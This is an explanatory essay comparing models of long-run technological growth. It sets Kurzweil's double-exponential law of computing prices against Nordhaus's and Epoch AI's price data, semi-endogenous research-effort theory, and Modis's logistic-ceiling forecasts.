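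He also derives the double exponential a second way, from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard, proposed that a network of n users is worth n². Kurzweil prefers n · log n. If the internet doubled in size, he says, its value to him would rise but would not double. Adding this network effect to the growth of knowledge gives:

dW/dt = W + W · log W

This is the borderline equation that Moravec also solved, and its solution stays finite. With Metcalfe's n², the extra term would be W², and knowledge would reach infinity. Kurzweil's reason for preferring the logarithm is sensible, but other functions also fit it. If the value to each user rose as n^0.1, doubling the internet would raise that value by only 7%, and the equation would still have a singularity.

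Kurzweil also assumes that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), which he calls conservative because he thinks that innovations usually multiply one another. For example, if a better circuit, a better processor design and a faster algorithm each double the speed of a calculation, together they make it eight times as fast. If V rose as W^1.1 instead, the model would reach infinity even with constant resources. The double exponential needs several quantities to be related in just the right way, and the appendix gives little evidence that they are.

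### A century and a half of computing prices

The longest careful record of computing costs is William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), which starts with manual calculation and includes data on 187 devices. He defined one unit of computing power as the ability to add 20 nine-digit numbers in a second. For manual calculation, he used a 1909 report from Burroughs, an adding-machine maker, which found that a clerk took six times as long by hand as with a machine. From manual calculation to the computers of 2002, the computing power that a dollar bought, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of about 600 billion. Measured against wages instead of other prices, it rose by a factor of 4.7 trillion.

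Very little of this happened before the Second World War. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement over the entire preceding century. From the era of manual calculation to 1940, computing power per dollar grew by about 1.5% a year on average, which he thinks was close to productivity growth in the rest of the economy. Growth sped up sharply around 1940 and averaged nearly 50% a year from then until 2002. It was slower between 1960 and 1980 and had reached around 80% a year by the 1990s.

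Nordhaus's record is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. The appendix includes a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines, with S as calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^[6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

This implies a gain of about 6,000 times between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus warns that his figures for early machines have large errors, and that estimates for the same machine vary by as much as a factor of three, but this is far too little to close the gap. Part of the difference may come from which machines each of them included. If Nordhaus is right, the trend has lasted about 85 years, not 128. It also began during a world war, which casts some doubt on the claim that wars made no difference.

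Nordhaus's later figures support Kurzweil's view more strongly. Computing progress sped up after 1980, when population growth was already falling. If computing progress depended directly on the rate of population growth, it should have slowed. This is evidence against only the simplest form of this link, because a slowly growing population can still move more people into research, and world output kept growing throughout.

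*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), a broader study, gives less support to a plain exponential. It examines six series covering the storage, transmission and processing of information, with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so inferior products cannot make progress appear to reverse.

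Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential and the hyperbola:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the equation x′ = a · x^φ, φ equals 1 − λ, so a negative λ means φ is above 1. The best-fitting λ was negative in all six series, and the difference from zero was statistically significant, so the plain exponential was rejected every time. However, the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

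They then tried other accelerating curves, including Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials with a single break between them, which resembles Nordhaus's account. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. Nagy and colleagues consider these differences much too small to settle the matter. The curves give very different forecasts even though they are almost identical over the past.

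Treating information technology as a separate trend does not eliminate mathematical singularities, because they may appear in the computing data alone. The same data are also compatible with a single sudden jump in the growth rate rather than steady acceleration. Jurvetson had warned Nagy and colleagues that in this kind of analysis people can "tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They responded by estimating the date of the break from the data, but they still expected the broken exponential to predict poorly, since nobody knows when the trend might break again.

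Price-performance also differs from the world's total computing capacity. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in a 2011 *Science* paper that the world's capacity for general-purpose computing grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007. The total can grow because a dollar buys more computing or because people spend more on it, and Kurzweil's law describes only the growth in computing per dollar.

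### The dispute over Moore's law

Most people know the computing trend as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, became its best-known critic in the early 2000s. Arnold Kling quotes him in *The Pessimist* as saying, "Strictly speaking there is no such Law." Tuomi objects that people use the name for several different claims, some about the number of transistors on a chip and others about the cost of computing, and extend them far beyond the evidence. He treats the law as a modern myth that has spread into scientific articles, business leaders' speeches and government policy reports.

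He has a point about the history. Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* explains that the popular figure of 18 months is a blend of the two that Moore never gave. Even Nordhaus, who carefully checked his data on old calculating machines, writes that Moore forecast 18 months.

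In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil defends his law by describing Moore's law as one manifestation of a longer trend that began before transistors existed and will continue with whatever replaces them. Jurvetson similarly points out that customers buy speed and storage, and have no reason to care how many transistors are inside. This defence answers the objection about competing definitions, since calculations per second per dollar is a single measure, but it doesn't answer the objection about evidence. Nordhaus's finding that the trend was flat for a century before 1940 is a much bigger problem for a universal law than any confusion over whether the doubling time is 18 months or two years.

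Critics also often accuse Kurzweil of choosing technologies that fit the law. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that plenty of technologies have violated the law and that Kurzweil does not mention them. A commenter replied that the criticism would be much more useful with specific examples. Within information technology, at least, Nagy and colleagues found acceleration in storage and transmission as well as in computing, using data that other researchers had collected. Their finding makes selective choice a less likely explanation for the computing trend, but it does not support the broad version of the law.

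### What has happened since 2005

A double exponential should be easiest to recognise in recent years, when its growth rate is highest. Kurzweil's formula puts the doubling time at just over 13 months in 2005 and under 11 months in 2023. His later figures don't show this acceleration. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, some twenty times more than he reports. Even a constant doubling time of one year, the rate he gave in 2005, would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times.

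Computing has therefore grown more slowly since 2005 than Kurzweil said it was growing then. Nagy and colleagues used data from a collection published in 2006, so the steady acceleration they found mostly predates the slowdown. Kurzweil's 2024 book describes the long-term trend as exponential and shows it as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where a double exponential would curve upwards.

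Some measurements show a bigger slowdown. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, using data up to early 2017, estimated that computing took between 10 and 16 years to become ten times cheaper, which means performance per dollar grew only 15% to 26% a year. AI chips have improved faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates last updated in November, puts their growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year, based on sales up to the end of 2025. The average performance per dollar of the chips bought each year rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025.

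The 49% seems to hold over a longer period too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times better value. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year, close to Jurvetson's average for 128 years and Nordhaus's for 1940 to 2002. Performance per dollar seems to have grown at about this rate for decades, with faster and slower stretches, and the rate itself shows no clear sign of rising.

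Estimates differ partly because people count different things as a calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second figure is twice as large because the numbers are half as long. AI models can work with short numbers, so they benefit from the extra speed, but it is much less useful for weather forecasting. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress.

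*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a 2023 LessWrong post, defends the double exponential against such figures. It argues that a trend fitted to recent data captures only one technology as it nears the top of its S-curve, and misses the next technology that will restore the longer trend. A forecaster who extended an exponential at any point in the last century would have guessed too low. The post predicts that computing will become roughly 1,000 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, compared with about ten times on an exponential trend.

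The double exponential has predicted too much progress so far. Kurzweil's formula implies an improvement of about eight times between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured 2.5 times. A new technology could still put the forecast back on track, but it would have to make up the shortfall as well as restore the old growth rate. When a commenter objected that transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, the reply was that growing demand for AI would make chips cheaper even if they did not get much faster, so this is primarily "an economic argument". Factories do become more efficient when they produce more, but this defence makes progress in computing depend on demand from the rest of the economy, which contradicts the claim that the two are independent.

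Spending has been less regular than Kurzweil's model assumes. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. This sixteenfold rise followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. People spent more because computers had become able to do more, and a fixed growth rate for N leaves out that feedback. AI chips are only part of all computing, and buying a chip is different from paying for research into the next one. The rise therefore does not mean that N itself grew sixteenfold, but it is hard to describe as steady growth of a few per cent a year.

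### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹. He used the lower figure. The formula in his appendix implies that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and that one cent would buy the same amount around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, which he took to be the capacity of ten billion human brains.

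The 2023 date has passed, so we can check it. Dividing Epoch AI's figures by eight converts them to 8-bit operations, the unit used for the other figures below.

| Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Factor short of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold, early 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 × 10¹³ | 143 |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 (*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 77 |
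| Average AI chip sold, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 57 |
| Google TPU v6e (Epoch AI) | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 22 |

Hardware in 2023 fell short by a factor of roughly 100, though the size of the shortfall depends somewhat on the choice of machine. A commenter on *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argued for the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card whose specialised AI circuits would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 24. Other choices would increase it, since the figure for the Google chip uses what Google pays to have it made, without a seller's profit. All of these figures also use peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. At 49% growth a year, the average AI chip would reach 10¹⁶ in about 2036, thirteen years late. Kurzweil's formula was already almost 600 times above the average chip at the end of 2025, and it would still be far ahead in 2036.

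Although this forecast was off by a decade, AI has not obviously been delayed by as much, because AI companies don't limit themselves to $1,000 of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold each year. Most of the increase therefore came from larger budgets. A forecast based only on price-performance would have badly underestimated this growth. Anyone extrapolating it has to consider how long budgets can grow by 250% a year in a world economy that grows by 3%.

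In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a person exchanging text messages with it could not tell it from a human. He places the singularity around 2045. He repeated both dates in a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed on the website LifeArchitect as *Ray Kurzweil*, and called the 2045 date conservative.

In 2024, an interviewer asked Kurzweil why the singularity should take another 16 years if machines match every human skill by 2029 and double in power every few months. He answered, in the *Ray Kurzweil* transcripts, that by the singularity he means people merging with AI and so expanding their intelligence a millionfold. He expects tiny robots to connect brains to computers during the 2030s, and he does not expect the sudden intelligence explosion that Good described. The 2045 date therefore depends on medicine and brain implants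 as well as on computing. Even if the price of a calculation stays on trend, we can't use that trend to predict when surgeons will be able to connect a brain to the cloud.

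## The research-effort view: different growth rates from shared inputs

Kurzweil's equations leave out the number of people who design computers, though many growth economists think that number keeps computing on its trend. In their view, chips, crops and medicines all improve because people do research on them, and population and output limit how much research the world can do. But a given increase in research brings much faster progress in some fields than in others, so computing can improve much faster than the economy grows and still depend on it.

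### One equation for every technology

Economists call the theory semi-endogenous growth. Growth is "endogenous" when a model explains it, in this case through research. It is only "semi" because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds the theory around an equation for the growth rate of technology A. With θ as a constant that sets the scale, it is:

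A′/A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, measured as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. Dividing by the wage prevents a pay rise from counting as more research. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and lower if researchers partly repeat one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

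Constant research effort therefore can't sustain exponential growth. As A rises, A^(−β) falls, and so does the growth rate. The rate stays steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. Writing g for a growth rate, S^λ grows at λ · g_S and A^β grows at β · g_A, so the steady rate is:

g_A = λ · g_S / β

If λ is 1, β is 2 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves at a steady 2% a year. That rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. If the world suddenly doubled the share of people in research, progress would speed up and technology would be permanently better, but the growth rate would gradually return to its previous level.

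Kremer's equation, A′/A = b · L, is the special case in which everybody counts as a researcher, λ is 1 and β is 0. A singularity is possible even with a positive β if better technology leads to enough new researchers. In Malthus's world, better technology did this by raising population. If population rises in proportion to A^k, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λk−β), and technology reaches infinity in finite time whenever λk is greater than β. With Kremer's figure for land's share of output, k is about 3. The demographic transition prevented a singularity by this route. Open Philanthropy, in a report on whether growth could become explosive this century, dates the transition to about 1880. It assigns a probability of roughly 75% that semi-endogenous growth explains the steady growth since then.

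In Roodman's alternative, output pays for research directly, but researchers' pay rises with everyone else's. Suppose a country always spends 3% of its output on research. If output per person and wages both double, the research budget doubles too, but it pays for the same number of researchers as before. Roodman's loop therefore works only if money can buy substitutes for researchers' time, such as better instruments or computers.

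### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero. If it were, more researchers would permanently raise the growth rate. In the United States the number of researchers has risen many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling.

Economists had known this for years, and defenders of a zero β answered that the additional researchers might be spreading out over more and more products, so that the number working on each one stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies, for which they needed measures of both progress and the research behind it. They wanted to use Nordhaus's series on the price of light, but they could not work out whose research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

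Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, growing 35% a year compounded continuously (41% year over year). Bloom and colleagues added up the research effort of the companies responsible, including Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and found that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β had been zero, the extra researchers would have made progress 18 times as fast, and chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks.

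We can work out β from research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as the growth rate divided by research effort. When λ is 1, this equals θ · A^(−β), which falls at a rate of β · g_A a year. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold in about 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while density grew at a steady 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.7% a year, so β is 6.7/35, or about 0.2.

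*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that research productivity, defined the same way, fell by about 5% a year for the US economy as a whole, though Ando, Bessen and Wang dispute what the decline means. Jones gives a β of about 3, which matches that decline if productivity grew by about 1.7% a year. A cruder check gives a similar β of 3.4, since the number of US researchers grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and productivity has grown by roughly 1% a year over the past half century.

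Bloom and colleagues found a positive β in almost every area they studied, including crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales of individual firms. The highest values, around 6 or 7, were for corn and soybeans. In a follow-up mentioned on the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund took the same approach outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

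With λ at 1, the steady-rate formula gives the growth that each field would get from the same increase in research effort:

| Field | β | Effort grows 7% a year | Effort grows 3% a year | Effort grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| US productivity | 3 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Corn and soybean yields | 6.5 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the gap between chip density growth and productivity growth comes from the difference in β. Research effort on chips grew about 1.6 times as fast as the number of researchers in rich countries did before 2003, but chip density grew more than twenty times as fast as productivity.

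A low β for chips explains less than it seems to, because β is a ratio of two growth rates and a low value mostly restates that chips improve quickly for the research they get. The value of β also depends on the choice of units. If we measured chips by the square root of their density, progress would be 17.5% a year and β would be 0.4, even though the chips would be the same. In any units, though, if the growth rate of research effort halves permanently, the predicted steady rate of progress halves in every field, including computing.

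### If research effort stops growing

If the number of researchers stops growing altogether, exponential progress ends. With S constant, the solution of the equation is:

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is the growth rate when S stops rising. The growth rate falls to half of g₀ after 1/(β · g₀) years. For chips, with β at 0.2 and g₀ at 35%, that is about 14 years. After thirty years, chips would be about 290 times as dense as at the start, compared with 36,000 times if the exponential had continued. For the economy, with β at 3 and a starting rate of 1%, thirty years would bring a gain of 24% instead of 35%. Technology would keep improving without limit in both cases, and in computing the slower path would still look spectacular by the standards of any other industry.

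The growth of research effort may already be slowing. Jones reports that the number of US researchers grew by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, down from 3.4%. In the rich countries of the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but with China and Russia included it barely changed, from 3.2% to 3.0%. Which trend better reflects the growth of research effort depends on how much Chinese research advances technology and how much of it catches up with what others already know, which Jones leaves open.

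If the US slowdown is permanent, the steady growth rate falls by the same proportion, 38%. For chips, growth would eventually fall from 35% to about 22% a year, and it would take about eleven years to fall halfway. Even a large slowdown in research could therefore take a decade or more to show up clearly in the computing data.

### A falling population

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks, which Jones thinks is a real possibility. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, and a stable population requires slightly more than two.

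Suppose the number of people, and therefore of researchers, falls by a fraction η each year. Technology then stops at a finite level:

A* = A₀ · [1 + β · g₀/(λη)]^(1/β)

Jones assumes that growth starts at 1% a year and that the population shrinks by 1% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the formula gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, so income per person would level off about 60% above its present value. With λ at 3/4 and β at 2, which fit the same history, it would level off about 90% higher. Even with β at zero, it would level off at 2.7 times its present value. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

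If everyone has some chance of a useful idea, even a small constant population can improve its technology without limit, though more and more slowly, while a shrinking population can improve it only up to a limit. In this model, growth continues if families settle at 2.2 children but not at 1.9, even though the difference matters little to any one family. Jones also finds that after enough years of population decline, even the best available policy may no longer restore growth.

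The same formula gives a much higher ceiling for chips. With β at 0.2, starting growth of 35% and researchers declining by 1% a year, A*/A₀ is 8⁵, or about 33,000. That equals another thirty years of Moore's law at its historical pace, although reaching half of that gain would take nearly two centuries. Physical limits would probably stop transistors from shrinking long before the shortage of researchers did. If the estimates of β are roughly right, a falling population threatens growth in living standards much more than it threatens computing.

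### Where more researchers could come from

Population growth has not been the main source of American growth, even in Jones's theory. US GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1950, and he attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. He attributes 0.7 points to the rising share of people who do research, 0.5 to more education, 0.3 to better matching of people and resources to jobs, and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work.

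All of these except population growth have a limit, since schooling can't last longer than a lifetime and no country can have more than 100% of its people in research. If the others reached their limits, growth in GDP per person would fall to 0.3% a year. But the limit on research is a long way off. By the OECD's count, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. Even if population stopped growing today, research effort could rise by 3% a year for about seventy years before 1% of the world's people were researchers.

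Jones also thinks the world wastes much of its talent. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and most people in both countries have had little chance to become inventors. He can imagine development multiplying the number of researchers by three or even seven, which would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, annual growth would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The effect on computing could be far larger. With β at 0.2, tripling the number of chip researchers would eventually make chips 243 times as dense as they would otherwise be.

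Women made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Brouillette that removing the barriers women face could raise US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century.

These replies make a good case that population is unlikely to halt technological progress in the next few decades. But each describes a one-off gain, which can't sustain exponential growth in the very long run, however large it is. Education has the same limitation. Researchers with twenty years of schooling are more productive than those with none, but if every generation gets the same twenty years, each generation will be no more productive than the last. The main exception would be AI that does research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to that case.

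### Measuring effort and ideas

Any estimate of β depends on whose research is counted. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that a count can miss research in neighbouring fields or improvements in equipment. In a young field, a narrow count also tends to grow much faster than a broad one, because it starts from few people. This could easily apply to chips, where the companies' own research staffs may have grown 18-fold while the wider pool of physicists, chemists and toolmakers they relied on grew more slowly. If the relevant pool grew by 3.5% a year, β for chips would be 0.1 instead of 0.2.

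Erdil and colleagues also describe a basic test for any measure of research effort. The equation should fit the record of progress better with the measure included than with λ set to zero, which removes research effort from the equation. They report that often no available measure passes. This matters for the dispute with Kurzweil and Jurvetson because a λ of zero means that technology advances independently of research effort.

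Research effort and technology have both risen fairly smoothly for decades, which makes it hard to separate the effect of research from the passage of time. The failure therefore doesn't show that research is useless. But it does mean the belief that more researchers speed up progress rests largely on theory and common sense, and the exact values of λ and β deserve little confidence.

Ideas are also hard to measure. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. They found the same pattern as Bloom and colleagues did. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

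For the first step, they counted patents and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. In the 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 4.8% more. For the second step, they found that firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and that this link had not weakened. Growth was lower after 2002 for reasons unrelated to firms' own ideas. Regulation and weaker competition are possible causes, but the study doesn't establish which.

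Fort and colleagues also object that nobody observes β. Economists infer it from the gap between research and growth, and they can close any gap by choosing a new β for each field and period. This is a serious problem for the economy-wide β of 3, because many things besides ideas affect productivity, but it matters less for chips, since engineers can count transistors.

Rising patents per dollar are also compatible with a positive β. With λ at 1, the number of new ideas per unit of research effort is A′/S = θ · A^(1−β), which rises as A grows if β is below 1. The patent evidence therefore fits a β of 0.2 or 0.5 but not 3. Exponential growth would still require ever more research at any positive β, but a lower β would let income rise further in the Empty Planet scenario before leveling off. At 0.5, with Jones's other figures, income would level off at 2.25 times its present value instead of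 1.6 times. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, so a β of 3 remains possible if unpatented ideas have become much harder to find.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, but each doubling now adds around a million times as many transistors as one did in the early 1970s. Ideas have therefore become far easier to find if measured by transistors added per researcher. Percentage growth is still the right measure for forecasting a singularity, because the question is whether exponential growth can continue.

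### Does research drive progress, or follow profits?

Ando and colleagues doubt that research has become less productive, because companies don't behave as if it has. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity at private firms falls by 8% to 10% a year. Managers should have noticed a decline that steep and cut their research budgets, but US firms have spent more on research, even relative to the size of the economy. Using Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando and colleagues estimate that the return on an additional dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They suggest that new products now make rivals' products obsolete sooner, so firms must keep innovating just to stay in business.

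A firm can earn a high return on research even as ideas get harder to find, because its earnings from a better chip depend on how many it can sell. Even if doubling chip density takes 18 times as many researchers, it is still worth paying for when the market has grown more than 18-fold.

But this also suggests that cause and effect may run the other way. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so better chips may be the reason they can afford more researchers. Density rose about a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold, so effort rose roughly in proportion to A^0.2. If progress itself caused all of that increase, and β is 0.2 and λ is 1, then S^λ and A^(−β) cancel in the equation, and chips would improve exponentially without population growth, much as Kurzweil believes. The historical figures would be the same in either case, because β comes from the ratio of the two growth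 rates, whichever one caused the other. Sales may even drive progress without additional research if costs fall as factories gain experience, as under Wright's law.

Profits can't keep chip research growing faster than the rest of the economy indefinitely. When research effort grows by 7% a year and the population by 1%, the share of people working on chips doubles about every twelve years. That can go on for a long time if the share starts very small, but the industry would eventually need more researchers than there are people in the world.

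## The view that no series is heading for a singularity

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, thinks everything that grows eventually meets a limit, including hiring by chip companies. He therefore rejects any forecast that extends an accelerating curve, whether of population, output or computing. Robin Hanson also rejects a single accelerating curve, but he expects another jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry.

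### Growth towards a ceiling

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a rule that biologists apply to rabbits in a fenced field. The number of new rabbits depends on how many there are already and on how much room is left. If X is the number of rabbits and M is the most the field can feed, then:

X′ = α · X · (1 − X/M)

The solution is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shaped curve and levels off at M:

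X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when X reaches half its ceiling, and α is the initial growth rate. While X is small compared with M, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and growth looks exponential, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by about 10% a year.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
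|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 60 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,000 |

After twenty years the first two quantities differ by only 6%, which is less than the error in most historical data, even though one has a ceiling ten times the other's.

Modis's own work on world population has the same problem. His fit to figures since 1950 gives about 9 billion people in 2040, with little growth after that. His fit to figures from the year 0 to 2000, at fifty-year intervals, gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. (He says that population had reached 23% of this second ceiling, which can't be right, since six billion is about 0.3% of it.)

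Modis tries to narrow the range by asking when an S-curve becomes visibly different from an exponential. In 2012 he chose a gap of 15%, which occurs when the ceiling is about seven times the present level. In *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, Modis (2013) chose 25%, which puts the ceiling at five times the present level. These multiples are minimums for a trend that still looks exponential. For a maximum, he compares a growing technology to a seedling, which rabbits can easily eat until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. He concludes that anything with a serious impact on society can increase at most 14-fold.

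The seedling analogy fits computing poorly, because computing had been changing society for decades before Nvidia's value for money improved 37-fold between 2016 and 2025.

### Ceilings for GDP

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis found that an S-curve fitted US GDP about three times better than an exponential, by a standard measure of the gap between curve and data. He forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013. His 2013 paper fitted S-curves to about eighty years of US GDP per person, with and without adjusting for inflation.

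The fit in current dollars had a ceiling of about $63,800 per person, with growth projected to slow to 1.1% a year by 2020 and 0.5% by 2030. Actual GDP per person passed that ceiling around 2019 and was above $80,000 by 2023. High inflation after the pandemic explains part of the error, but Modis had also used his two curves to forecast inflation, and they implied falling prices. Japan was his clearest example of a completed S-curve, having reached its ceiling of about ¥4 million per person in the early 1990s. By 2024 its GDP per person was nearly ¥5 million.

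The inflation-adjusted forecast has done better. It puts US output per person in 2024 at about $52,400 in 2005 dollars, within a few per cent of the actual figure. But steady growth of 2% a year from 2012 would have come about as close, so twelve more years of data do not distinguish the two curves. For China and India, Modis expected ceilings of five to ten times their levels at the time. He based that range on the 25% gap and the seedling analogy because the Chinese and Indian data still looked exponential.

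Some of his other forecasts concern things that had already begun to level off, or seemed to. Using data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all US deaths, when many people feared far worse, and by 1995 it had done so. He also projected that internet use would level off at 72% of Americans and about 67% of people in the European Union, but it is now above 90% in both places.

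Modis accepts that a new S-curve can begin after a big enough change, as he thinks happened to the German economy after the Second World War. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any series that exceeds its predicted ceiling may have started a new curve.

### Fewer milestones

From the same milestones, Modis draws the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil. He assumes that they are all equally important, and defines importance (I) as the change a milestone brings (ΔC) multiplied by the time until the next one (ΔT). This gives:

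ΔC = I/ΔT

A milestone with 25 years until the next one therefore brings twice as much change as a milestone with 50.

Modis fitted two curves to the gaps between 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. In the first, which he calls exponential, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. Despite its name, this curve has a mathematical singularity, because the gaps shrink by a constant proportion. It predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change by about 2023. The second curve is bell-shaped, like the yearly growth of a quantity on an S-curve, and predicted milestones in 2033 and 2078. Both fitted the older milestones about equally well. They differed mainly at the most recent milestone, which the exponential overshot.

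In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, an update that began as a talk in 2021, Modis (2024) reports that none of the five milestones on the exponential curve had appeared. This is strong evidence against that curve but much weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who never expected a singularity in 2023. In another update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis suggested that AI might be part of the milestone due around 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as having arrived in 2023, ten years early, and moved the next milestone to about 2050.

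One milestone in the three decades since the internet is close to what Modis predicted, but there is no sign yet of the slowdown he forecast. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists milestones whose last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gap is the shortest on the list, so by his own formula the internet brought more change than any earlier milestone. The fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.7, just beyond the last data point. It predicts a gap of about 27 years after AI, almost the same as the one before, and then a longer gap of about 35 years. A milestone that arrives early could count against the slowdown before 2050, but nobody will be able to confirm the slowdown until the second half of the century.

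Who decides what counts as a milestone also matters. In 2012 Modis made light of a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list, but by 2026 he had included social media in the AI milestone. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events behind the revised list.

Modis's recent papers also connect the milestones to population. His fit puts the peak in the number of people added to the world each year at 1997, about 25 years before the peak in change. That gap is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. This resembles the linked view, with a peak in place of the singularity. But two bell-shaped curves are easy to line up by shifting one in time, and Modis does not claim to have proved that population growth causes change.

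### When a new device takes over

Kurzweil agrees that each device follows an S-curve. In a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he says that Modis confuses the device with what it does. Calculations per second per dollar kept rising as each device replaced the last. He adds that GDP, population and AIDS deaths are not information technologies, so their slowdown is irrelevant to his argument. The number of internet users has to level off too, because there are only so many people.

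Modis had anticipated this reply. He argues that successive small S-curves trace out a larger one, which has its own ceiling. As the larger curve levels off, each new product adds less and is replaced sooner. He estimates that the process is about 87% complete when products last only 30% as long as the longest-lived one did. He applied this to versions of Windows and expected their development to end by the late 2020s, along with Moore's law.

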